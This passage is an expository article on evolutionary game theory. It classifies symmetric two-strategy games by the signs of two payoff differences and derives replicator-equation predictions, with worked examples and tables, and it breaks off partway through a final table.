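# Classifying symmetric two-strategy games by the signs of their payoffs and predicting how populations evolve

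## Payoffs, strategies and evolving populations: the background

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one player's choice depends on what other players choose. One of its smallest cases is the symmetric 2×2 game, in which two interchangeable players have the same two strategies. Evolutionary game theory places such a game inside a population. Individuals meet and play, and those who do well leave more copies of their strategy than those who do badly, so the mix of strategies shifts. Four payoffs describe a symmetric 2×2 game completely. The signs of two differences between these payoffs determine which of four types it is (prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, harmony or stag hunt), and each type comes with a prediction about where the population will end up.

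### The payoff matrix

By convention the two strategies are "cooperate" and "defect", and the letters R, S, T and P stand for the payoffs:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator gets | R | S |
| a defector gets | T | P |

Each entry is the payoff to the row player, whose strategy is listed on the left. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. One table is enough for both players because neither has a special role, such as buyer or seller.

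Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police separate two suspects and offer each a shorter sentence for confessing. The payoffs are the reductions in sentence. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing as defecting. If the other stays silent, confessing brings 5 instead of 3. If the other confesses, confessing brings 1 instead of 0. So both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying silent.

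Outside the story, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels for the two rows. A cooperator can be a microbe that makes a substance that also benefits its neighbours, and a defector can be a microbe of the same species that doesn't make it, though neither chooses what it does. The labels can also stand for learned habits. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* applies the theory to people who stick to a behaviour until imitation or trial and error changes it. Swapping the labels exchanges R with P and S with T but leaves the game the same, so writers often call the type that does better among its own kind the cooperator. The words still have associations that may not fit the four payoffs, and Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that biologists should reconsider the terminology, partly for this reason.

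### Payoffs as offspring

Classical game theory assumes that players reason about what to do, and its payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how much a player wants each outcome. Neither idea applies easily to a snake or a deer. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) made the theory applicable to animals in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* by treating payoffs as measures of what a contest contributes to an individual's reproductive success, which biologists call fitness.

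The change also makes it easier to compare different kinds of outcome. It is hard to say how a person weighs money against the risk of injury, but Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, pointed out that for animals every outcome can be measured on a single scale, its effect on reproduction. If two animals compete for an item of food, the payoff for winning is the energy the loser must use to find another item like it, not the energy in the food. Similarly, the payoff for winning a territory is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place.

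A strategy also came to mean a rule of behaviour that an individual inherits. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, require it to specify what the individual will do in every situation it may face. A pure strategy always prescribes the same action in the same situation. A mixed strategy prescribes each action with some probability, for instance "cooperate one time in three". Classical theorists thought of a player who randomises, but in a population, the shares of individuals playing each pure strategy can replace these probabilities. If a third of the individuals always cooperate and the rest always defect, an individual who meets a random member of the population faces the same odds as one whose opponent cooperates one time in three.

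This gives a simple formula for how well each type does. Write x for the share of cooperators. A cooperator who meets opponents at random earns on average

xR + (1 − x)S,

and a defector earns

xT + (1 − x)P.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and x = 1/2, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, the share of defectors will grow, which changes what both types earn in the next round. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the shares change, so it can be used to predict how the population evolves.

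Strategies can spread through learning, copying and even infection, as well as through inheritance, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. The mathematician John Nash had an early version of this idea in a passage of his thesis that he left unpublished. He noted that players do not need full knowledge of the game or a talent for complex reasoning, provided that they accumulate experience of which strategies bring good payoffs (Sigmund 2005, *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*).

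### Why animals fight with restraint

This work began with the question of why animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The winner gains mates or territory, so one might expect natural selection to produce fights to the death. The usual explanation in the 1960s was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this relies on selection between groups, which is likely to be effective only in special circumstances, and they asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

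George Price had sketched an answer in a manuscript on antlers and combat, submitted to *Nature* in 1968. According to Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, the journal rejected it because it was too long. John Maynard Smith, who had refereed it, was impressed, and he and Price eventually published together.

Their paper reports a computer simulation with five strategies. In each contest, two animals take turns choosing a conventional move, a dangerous move or retreat. "Mouse" never makes dangerous moves and retreats if its opponent makes one. "Hawk" always makes dangerous moves. "Bully" attacks but backs down if the opponent fights back. "Retaliator" fights conventionally unless attacked, and then strikes back. "Prober-Retaliator" behaves much like Retaliator but occasionally attacks unprovoked. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury,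 and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. The program ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings.

Hawks averaged 80.0 points against Mice but −19.5 against each other. Mice averaged 19.5 against Hawks, because they ran away unhurt and saved time. Mice can therefore invade a population of Hawks. The authors concluded that the population would come to consist mainly of Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, both of which fight with restraint most of the time. They acknowledged that this result depends on the numbers used. If a dangerous move injures 90% of the time, or if retreating carries the same penalty as a serious injury, Hawk prevails.

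Many later accounts credit the 1973 paper with the simpler hawk-dove game, which Leimar and McNamara say is strictly speaking incorrect. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes hawk-dove as a one-move simplification of the five-strategy simulation. Maynard Smith and Parker set out its two-strategy matrix in 1976. Hawks escalate until someone retreats or gets hurt. Doves display, and retreat if the opponent escalates. Suppose an injury does more harm than the prize does good. A lone hawk among doves takes every prize without a fight, so it does better than the doves. A lone dove among hawks wins nothing but avoids injury, so it does better than the hawks, who on average lose more from fighting each other than they gain. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture, with fewer hawks the more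 harmful injury is relative to the value of the prize.

Retaliation has held up less well as a biological explanation than the method used to study it. Leimar and McNamara conclude from fifty years of later work that threats of retaliation are not the crucial factor, and that how much future reproduction an animal stands to lose matters more. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

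### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Two definitions make the reasoning about lone hawks and doves exact. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to strategy A against strategy B.

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a symmetric game, the term can also apply to a single strategy. A is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, so that E(A, A) ≥ E(B, A) for every alternative B. It is a strict Nash equilibrium if every alternative does worse against A, so that E(A, A) > E(B, A). In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a defector brings 1 and cooperating brings 0, so defection is a strict Nash equilibrium. Cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

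An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare alternative cannot invade once everyone uses it. Maynard Smith and Price stated this as a condition on payoffs. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, either

E(A, A) > E(B, A),

or

E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

The second line deals with ties. If T in the prisoner's dilemma is lowered from 5 to 3, cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, since a defector among cooperators earns 3, the same as the cooperators. But it isn't evolutionarily stable, because against a defector, a cooperator gets 0 and another defector gets 1. Defectors can increase by chance while they are rare, and once they begin to meet each other they have the advantage.

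The 1973 simulation contains such a tie. Retaliator and Mouse each score 29.0 against themselves and against each other, because neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no other strategy did better against it, but it doesn't meet their own formal definition when compared with Mouse. This affects the outcome because, by their calculation, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type once Mice exceed 7% of the population.

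A strict Nash equilibrium is always evolutionarily stable, because it satisfies the first line of the definition. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, show what this means for an actual invasion. Let a small share ε of cooperators enter a population of defectors. The residents' average payoff exceeds the newcomers' by

(1 − ε)(P − S) + ε(T − R).

The first term comes from meetings with defectors, which are nearly all the meetings when ε is small. If P is greater than S, this term outweighs the other for small enough ε, whatever T and R are, so the cooperators decline.

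The condition that the invading group be "small enough" can be a real restriction. If R and T exchange values, so that R = 5 and T = 3, with S = 0 and P = 1 as before, the residents' advantage becomes (1 − ε) − 2ε, or 1 − 3ε. Defectors then resist any group of cooperators smaller than a third of the population but lose to a larger one. Evolutionary stability requires only that some such threshold exists, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call an invasion barrier.

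Not every evolutionarily stable strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium. Roca and colleagues give a hawk-dove game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, where doves take the cooperators' row. Neither pure strategy is a best reply to itself. Against the mixed strategy "play dove with probability 1/3", a dove earns 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3, and a hawk earns 5 × 1/3 = 5/3. Every strategy earns the same against the mixture, so its evolutionary stability depends on the second line of the definition. Against an opponent who plays dove with probability q, the mixture earns 3(1/3 − q)² more than the opponent's strategy would earn against itself. This difference is positive for every q other than 1/3, so the mixture is evolutionarily stable.

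### The baseline assumptions

The simplest predictions rest on six assumptions, and much of the later theory consists of relaxing them.

- The population is very large. Chance differences between individuals average out, and each type's success equals its expected payoff.
- Individuals meet at random, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A population of this kind is called well-mixed.
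- There is no mutation. An invasion starts from a few newcomers, but no steady supply of new mutants follows them.
- The game is the only source of differences in fitness. Tarnita and Traulsen stress how strong this is: without the game, all types would have to grow at the same rate.
- The payoffs stay fixed. In the standard hawk-dove game the cost of a fight is a given number, although, as *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* points out, evolution might reduce that cost as well.
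- There are only two strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable only relative to a list of alternatives, and a longer list can change the answer. The mathematician John Haigh, in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, showed that a game with two pure strategies always has an evolutionarily stable strategy, while a game with three may have none.

Under these assumptions, games can be classified by whether each strategy can spread when rare. A rare defector among cooperators meets almost only cooperators, so it earns T while they earn R, and it spreads if T is greater than R. Similarly, a rare cooperator among defectors earns S while they earn P, and it spreads if S is greater than P. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defectors can spread when rare, while in the hawk-dove game both strategies can. Leaving ties aside, each condition either holds or fails, which gives four possible cases.

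## Reducing a payoff matrix to two signs and naming the game

The signs of two payoff differences distinguish the four cases. The first, u = T − R, is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating against a cooperator. The second, v = S − P, is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting against a defector. Rare defectors spread if u is positive, and rare cooperators spread if v is positive. In a well-mixed population, nothing else in the matrix affects which strategy does better.

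### From four payoffs to two numbers

Suppose everyone receives a bonus k whenever the opponent cooperates. This adds k to the first column of the matrix, so R becomes R + k and T becomes T + k. If a share x of the population cooperates, every individual meets a cooperator with probability x, whatever its own strategy. The average payoffs of cooperators, defectors and the whole population therefore all rise by kx, and the differences between them stay the same. A bonus k for meeting defectors adds k(1 − x) to all three averages, which also leaves the differences unchanged.

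Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, proves this for any number of strategies, provided that evolution depends only on payoff differences, either between strategies or between a strategy and the population average. The replicator equation meets this condition.

Since the constants make no difference, one can choose them to simplify the matrix. Subtracting R from the first column and P from the second leaves

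| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator gets | 0 | v |
| a defector gets | u | 0 |

For the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, this means taking 3 off the first column and 1 off the second, which gives u = 2 and v = −1. From the reduced matrix, defectors out-earn cooperators by

xu − (1 − x)v.

At x = 1/2 the difference is 1.5, the same as between the averages of 3 and 1.5 that the full matrix gives.

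Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number multiplies u and v by that number, and adding the same number to all four leaves u and v unchanged. Neither operation changes the signs, so the game keeps its name. Requejo-Martínez describes the prisoner's dilemma using prison sentences of 0, 1, 3 and 5 years, which become payoffs of 0, −1, −3 and −5. Incriminating a silent partner saves one year, so u = 1. Staying silent when the partner talks adds two years, so v = −2. The numbers differ from those above, but u and v have the same signs.

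Adding a constant to a row, however, can change the signs, because it changes the payoffs of only one strategy. Adding 3 to the cooperators' row of the prisoner's dilemma gives R = 6 and S = 3, so u = −1 and v = 2, and cooperation becomes the better choice against either opponent.

Column constants can matter too if some individuals play more games than others. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) considers players on a network who add up their payoffs from all their neighbours. If every payoff rises by 1, a player with ten neighbours gains 10 and a player with two gains 2, so the difference between their totals changes. Averaging the payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them removes the problem.

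### The four games

| Game | Sign of u | Sign of v | Cooperator's row (R, S) | Defector's row (T, P) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | + | − | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Snowdrift | + | + | 3, 1 | 5, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | − | − | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Harmony | − | + | 4, 2 | 3, 1 | −1 | 1 |

When u is positive, a player can do better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating in return, so there is a temptation to defect. When v is negative, a player who cooperates with a defector ends up worse off than one who defects too, so cooperating is risky. Luthi and colleagues call these motives "greed" and "fear".

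The prisoner's dilemma has both, so confessing is better whatever the other suspect does.

The snowdrift game has temptation but no risk. A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Each wants the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the example, a driver gets 5 by waiting while the other shovels, 3 if both shovel, 1 by shovelling alone and 0 if neither shovels. The best choice is always the opposite of the other player's. The game is also called "Chicken", after the story of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Roca and colleagues note that the hawk-dove game belongs here too, with doves as the cooperators.

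The stag hunt has risk without temptation. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while each can catch rabbits alone. Sharing a stag brings each hunter 4, hunting rabbits brings 3, and waiting for a stag without a partner brings 0. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a hunter who doubts the partner has a reason to go after rabbits. In Requejo-Martínez's version, a lone rabbit hunter catches more than one who has to share the rabbits, so T exceeds P. In the example here, T and P are equal, but this difference doesn't affect either sign.

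Harmony has neither temptation nor risk. Cooperating brings 1 more than defecting, whether the opponent cooperates or defects. The game has no story as familiar as those of the other three, presumably because the players have no problem to solve. An example would be a behaviour that benefits the individual who performs it and also helps a neighbour. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, gives "Invisible Hand" as an alternative name, since players who pursue only their own interest end up cooperating.

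### Swapped labels and a third sign

A classification should stay the same when we swap the labels "cooperate" and "defect". After the swap, the new u is the old S − P and the new v is the old T − R, so u and v change places. Snowdrift and stag hunt games are still classified the same way, because u and v have the same sign in each, but a prisoner's dilemma acquires the signs of harmony.

For example, suppose confessing counts as "cooperating" in the prisoner's dilemma. The rows become (1, 5) and (0, 3), so u = −1 and v = 2, which are the signs of the harmony game. The suspects still face the same choice and will still both confess, but each gets 1, when both would get 3 by staying silent. In the table's harmony game, both players get 4 by using the winning strategy and would get only 1 by using the other. The sign of a third difference, R − P, distinguishes the two cases.

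The same difference separates the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. In both games u is positive and v is negative, so defection is always the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma R is greater than P, and the players would be better off if both cooperated. In deadlock P is greater than R, and mutual defection suits them both. Adding 3 to the second column of the prisoner's dilemma turns it into a deadlock:

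| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator gets | 3 | 3 |
| a defector gets | 5 | 4 |

The values of u and v are still 2 and −1. A population that moves from all cooperators to all defectors will follow the same course in both games, but its average payoff falls from 3 to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and rises from 3 to 4 in deadlock. The two signs are therefore enough to predict which strategy wins, but not whether the population ends up better or worse off.

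One convention fixes the labels by calling the type that does better among its own kind the cooperator, so that R is greater than P. EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, follows this rule. The rule moves deadlock into the harmony quadrant, since the deadlock above becomes (4, 5) and (3, 3) after the swap, with u = −1 and v = 2. Biologists who have already chosen which behaviour to call cooperative may prefer to keep their labels and check R − P separately.

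### Twelve orderings

Four different payoffs can stand in 24 orders. Swapping the labels turns each order with P above R into one with R above P, which leaves twelve distinct games. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, take the same count from the taxonomy of 2×2 games by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer. The twelve orders fall unevenly into the four types:

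| Type | Orders with R > P |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P; T > S > R > P (Leader); S > T > R > P (Battle of the Sexes) |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S; R > P > T > S; R > P > S > T |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P; R > S > T > P; R > S > P > T; S > R > T > P (route choice); S > R > P > T (deadlock, relabelled) |

The prisoner's dilemma allows only one order of payoffs because its three conditions, T > R, R > P and P > S, combine into T > R > P > S. The other types allow more than one. In the snowdrift game, for instance, S can be anywhere above P.

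If the four payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all orders are equally likely, and one game in twelve is a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games*, Huertas-Rosero gets the same fraction geometrically. He subtracts the mean from the four payoffs and scales them to a fixed length, so that each game becomes a point on a sphere. Prisoner's dilemmas and deadlocks each cover a twelfth of the surface, while stag hunts and games with the signs of snowdrift each cover a quarter. These fractions don't indicate how common the games are in nature, where payoffs are hardly random draws.

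Leader and Battle of the Sexes have the signs of a snowdrift game, but in these two games a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection also helps the partner. In Leader, with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1), each player gets 2 if both cooperate. If one switches to defection, that player gets 4 and the other gets 3. If both switch, each gets only 1. In Battle of the Sexes, with rows (2, 4) and (3, 1), switching alone again helps both players, but the one who switches gets 3 and the partner gets 4.

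In the usual story for Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each can insist on their own favourite or go to the other's. They end up apart if both insist or both give way, but if both insist, each is at the event they prefer. Both therefore get a higher payoff when both insist than when both give way, so the rule that R exceeds P makes the person who insists the "cooperator".

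Another tradition uses a different set of four basic games. Helbing and colleagues describe how game theorists set aside the games whose equilibrium is the only efficient outcome, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, Leader and Battle of the Sexes. The last three have the signs of snowdrift, while stag hunt and harmony are excluded. This list is for identifying conflicts between two players. Whether S is above or below T matters little for a population in which each strategy can spread when rare.

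Many papers simplify the matrix further by setting R = 1 and P = 0. Any game with R greater than P can be put in this form by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P. The prisoner's dilemma then has rows (1, −1/2) and (2, 0). Only S and T remain free, so each of these games is a point in a plane with axes S and T. In this plane, u changes sign at the line T = 1 and v changes sign at the line S = 0.

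Authors usually show only part of this map. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) restricts S to values between −1 and 1 and T to values between 0 and 2, which gives each of the four types a square of equal size. Aydogmus covers the same area by letting u and v run from −1 to 1. This area includes all four types but only five of the twelve orders. Leader, Battle of the Sexes, route choice and deadlock fall outside it because they require S to be above 1.

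The normalisation fails when R equals P because it would require dividing by zero, even though u and v still have well-defined signs. When R is less than P, dividing by a negative number reverses both signs and can turn a snowdrift game into a stag hunt. Swapping the labels before dividing prevents this reversal.

### Payoffs built from benefits and costs

Biologists rarely start from four unrelated numbers. More often they write down what an action costs and what it achieves, and derive the payoffs from that. Three such models come up repeatedly:

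| | R | S | T | P | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | c | −c |
| Snowdrift | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 | c/2 | b − c |
| Hawk-dove | V/2 | 0 | V | (V − C)/2 | V/2 | (C − V)/2 |

In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so u = c and v = −c. If b is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If b falls below c, u and v stay the same, but R − P = b − c becomes negative, so the game is a deadlock.

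Requejo-Martínez concludes more generally from this calculation that if each action has fixed effects on the actor and the partner, and these effects add up, the game is either a prisoner's dilemma or harmony. It is harmony when the action benefits the actor, meaning c is negative. With additive effects, u always equals −v, so they never have the same sign. A snowdrift game or a stag hunt requires that the value of an action depends on what the other player does. In the snowdrift story, for example, a second shoveller halves the work, but the road is still cleared only once.

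In the snowdrift model, an open road is worth b to each driver, and clearing it takes a total effort of c, which the drivers split if both dig. The temptation u = c/2 is the half of the effort that a driver avoids by sitting still while the other digs. The other difference, v = b − c, is what a driver gains by clearing the road alone. Both are positive if c is less than b. For example, b = 4 and c = 2 give u = 1 and v = 2.

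As the snow gets deeper, c rises and the game changes type. Once c exceeds b, digging alone is no longer worthwhile, so v turns negative and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The drivers would still benefit from clearing the road together as long as c is less than 2b. Above 2b, even half the work outweighs the benefit of an open road, and the game becomes a deadlock.

In the hawk-dove game, V is the value of the prize (unrelated to the difference v) and C is the cost of an injury. Two doves share the prize, while two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or suffering C. If C is greater than V, both u and v are positive, and the game has the signs of snowdrift. If C is less than V, then v is negative and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a hawk does better than a dove against any opponent. The game cannot be a deadlock if C is positive, because R − P = C/2, so two doves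 do better than two hawks.

On the boundaries between types, one of the differences is zero. When c = b in the snowdrift model, or C = V in the hawk-dove game, v is zero and u is positive. Defectors then earn the same as cooperators when cooperators are very rare, and more when they are more common. If exactly one difference is zero, defection has the advantage when u is positive or v is negative, and cooperation has it when u is negative or v is positive. If both are zero, the strategies earn the same in every mixture, so selection favors neither. Ties between other payoffs, such as T = P in the table's stag hunt, do not affect the classification.

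### Conflicting names and notations

The signs identify a game more reliably than its name does, because sources define the same name differently. For harmony, Requejo-Martínez gives the order R > T > S > P, which is one of five possible orders. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* requires only that S and T both lie between P and R, so S may also exceed T. Aydogmus defines the game by u < 0 and v > 0 and leaves the order open. A result for "the harmony game" in one of these works may therefore not cover every game that another includes. Huertas-Rosero lists the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (3, 1) as "Cholesterol: friend or foe", a name taken from a course example about an uncertain health effect. The matrix is one of the example's two extreme scenarios.

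Some naming conflicts look like mistakes. Luthi and colleagues introduce the hawk-dove game and then the stag hunt, "which is also called the Snowdrift Game or Chicken". Taken literally, this gives the stag hunt two names for its opposite, the hawk-dove game. They probably meant the clause to describe hawk-dove, since a page later they give both games their usual payoff orders.

Barker-Clarke, Gray and colleagues (2025) make a similar but harder to spot mix-up in *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes*. They plot games between a wild type and a mutant in four quadrants. With the wild type in the cooperator's row, their vertical axis is u and their horizontal axis is v. They correctly say that the two types coexist in the top right quadrant, where both are positive, but call it "Harmony". They label the bottom left, where both are negative, "Snow Drift",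 and the bottom right, where the wild type has the advantage throughout, "Stag Hunt". Only "Prisoner's Dilemma", at the top left, matches the usual scheme. But they write that the wild type outgrows the mutant there, although by their matrix the mutant earns more against both opponents.

Notation can mislead in the same way:

- *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) classifies games by two parameters, A and B, whose signs are the reverse of those of u and v. Two positive values mean a stag hunt, and two negative values mean hawk-dove. Its x is also the share of defectors, so that x = 1 is the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma.
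- Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, write the normalised matrix with rows (1, U) and (V, 0). Their U has the same sign as v when R exceeds P. Their V, however, is the normalised T, so temptation begins at V = 1 and not at zero.
- Aydogmus uses u and v exactly as above, but describes v as measuring "the risk of cooperation". Since cooperating against a defector is costly when v is negative, a higher v means less risk.

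With any new source, the quickest check is to write out its matrix and calculate T − R and S − P.

### Common interest and conflict

A rival classification starts by asking how far the players' interests agree. It splits every payoff into the average of what the two players get and a remainder that one player gains at the other's expense. When a cooperator meets a defector, the average is M = (S + T)/2, and the defector gets d = (T − S)/2 more than that while the cooperator gets d less. When both players do the same thing there is nothing to divide unequally. The two parts of the matrix are

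| | Common interest: against a cooperator | Common interest: against a defector | Conflict: against a cooperator | Conflict: against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cooperator gets | R | M | 0 | −d |
| a defector gets | M | P | d | 0 |

The familiar differences are now sums of two effects:

u = (M − R) + d and v = (M − P) − d.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the table, M and d are both 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator lowers the pair's average by 0.5 but shifts 2.5 from the partner to the defector, so u = 2. Cooperating with a defector raises the average by 1.5 but shifts 2.5 to the partner, so v = −1. In both cases the conflict outweighs the common interest. In the deadlock with rows (3, 3) and (5, 4), M is 4 and d is 1. Defecting against a cooperator raises the average by 1 and shifts 1 to the defector, so both parts favor defecting.

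With the labels chosen so that d is positive, one can draw a boundary wherever M − R or M − P changes sign, and wherever two of M − R, M − P and d are equal in size. These boundaries produce 24 regions instead of four types. The extra boundaries are unnecessary for predicting how a well-mixed population evolves, and they separate games that evolve identically, such as a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock game that differ only by a constant added to one column.

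When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can do better by taking turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, than by always cooperating if M, the average of the lone cooperator's and lone defector's payoffs, is greater than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. This is true of every Leader and Battle of the Sexes game, and of some prisoner's dilemmas and some games in the harmony quadrant. In the snowdrift game with rows (3, 1) and (5, 0), M and R are both 3, so taking turns and steady cooperation give the same average payoff.

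Helbing and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with a game that has the signs of harmony. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. Each gets 0 points if both take the freeway and −200 if both take the side road. If they separate, the one on the freeway gets 300 and the other gets −100. With the freeway as "cooperate", u = −100 and v = 500, so the freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does. But two drivers who take turns on the freeway average 100 points each per round, compared with 0 if both always take it. Participants tended to choose the freeway at first, but often learned to take turns after many rounds. One pair settled into regular alternation after about 220 of 300 rounds.

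## Predicting the outcome in a large, well-mixed population

The signs of u and v show whether each strategy can spread when it is rare. Predicting where the population ends up also requires a rule for how it changes at every mixture in between. The usual rule is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced it in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* because biologists often discussed what happens away from an evolutionarily stable strategy, but nobody seemed to have a systematic theory of it. According to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026), Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in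 work on chemical networks.

### Deriving the equation

Taylor and Jonker consider individuals that reproduce asexually, keep the same strategy for life and pass it on to their offspring. They treat payoffs as growth rates, so that an individual with payoff F produces F·Δt additional individuals in a short time Δt. Let F be the average payoff of cooperators at the current mixture and G that of defectors. Cooperators then multiply at rate F, defectors at rate G, and the whole population at the average rate, xF + (1 − x)G. The cooperators' share changes according to the difference between their own growth rate and the average:

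dx/dt = x[F − (xF + (1 − x)G)].

This is the replicator equation for cooperators. The expression in square brackets simplifies to (1 − x)(F − G), so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(F − G).

Since F = xR + (1 − x)S and G = xT + (1 − x)P, the cooperators' advantage F − G equals (1 − x)v − xu. This gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x)v − xu].

The direction of change depends only on the cooperators' advantage, the term in square brackets. The factor x(1 − x) affects the speed. It is largest when the two types are equally common, and it is zero when either is absent.

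The equation describes each strategy's share of the population, which can fall even while the number of players using it rises. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, cooperators earn 3x on average, where x is their share, and this is positive. If payoffs were growth rates, the number of cooperators would keep rising while their share fell, because defectors would multiply faster. Adding the same death rate to both types could make both numbers fall, but the shares would change just as before.

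When x is close to 0, the equation is approximately dx/dt = vx, so a small group of cooperators grows exponentially at rate v, or shrinks if v is negative. Close to x = 1, the share of defectors, 1 − x, grows in the same way at rate u. Each type can therefore invade a population of the other if its growth rate is positive, and a larger rate means a faster invasion.

### Rest points and their stability

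A rest point is a mixture at which dx/dt is zero. The uniform populations x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points, because nobody can inherit a strategy that nobody uses. Any other rest point must be a mixture at which both strategies earn the same, so that (1 − x)v = xu. Solving for x gives

x* = v/(u + v).

The rest point lies strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if u and v have the same sign, because the cooperators' advantage changes linearly from v at x = 0 to −u at x = 1. If u and v have opposite signs, the advantage never crosses zero, and one strategy earns more at every mixture. Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, gives the rest point as S/(T + S − 1), which is the same formula with R = 1 and P = 0.

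A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. To check this, one calculates the slope of dx/dt as a function of x at the rest point. If the slope is k, a small deviation changes in proportion to e^(kt), so it dies out when k is negative and grows when k is positive. The slope is v at x = 0 and u at x = 1. For the mixed equilibrium, it helps to write the cooperators' advantage as (u + v)(x* − x). The slope at x* is then −(u + v)x*(1 − x*), which equals

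−uv/(u + v).

In a snowdrift game u and v are both positive, so this slope is negative and the mixture is stable. If the share of cooperators rises above its value in the mixture, defecting has the higher payoff and the share falls back; if it drops below, cooperating has the higher payoff and the share recovers. In a stag hunt u and v are both negative, so their product is positive but their sum is negative. This makes the slope positive and the mixture unstable. A few extra cooperators give cooperating the higher payoff, so their share keeps growing, while a few extra defectors cause it to keep shrinking.

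The population can therefore evolve in three ways. One strategy takes over from any starting mixture, the two coexist, or the population is bistable, meaning that either strategy can take over, depending on the starting mixture. The first case includes both the prisoner's dilemma and harmony, which differ in which strategy wins.

Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but some unstable ones are not. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a population made up only of cooperators stays that way until a defector appears. Taylor and Jonker note that evolutionary stability and the slope test also agree when there are two pure strategies. With three, they found a mixture that passes the slope test but is not evolutionarily stable.

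The slope test is inconclusive when the slope is zero, as it is at x = 0 when v = 0. The equation is then dx/dt = −ux²(1 − x). If u is positive, cooperators still disappear, but much more slowly, and their share eventually falls roughly as 1/(ut) instead of exponentially.

### The four games

The table gives the replicator equation for the four example games, with the value of dx/dt at five mixtures. Positive values mean cooperators are increasing.

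| Game | dx/dt | x = 0.1 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (u = 2, v = −1) | −x(1 − x)(1 + x) | −0.099 | −0.234 | −0.375 | −0.328 | −0.171 |
| Snowdrift (u = 2, v = 1) | x(1 − x)(1 − 3x) | 0.063 | 0.047 | −0.125 | −0.234 | −0.153 |
| Stag hunt (u = −1, v = −3) | x(1 − x)(4x − 3) | −0.234 | −0.375 | −0.250 | 0 | 0.054 |
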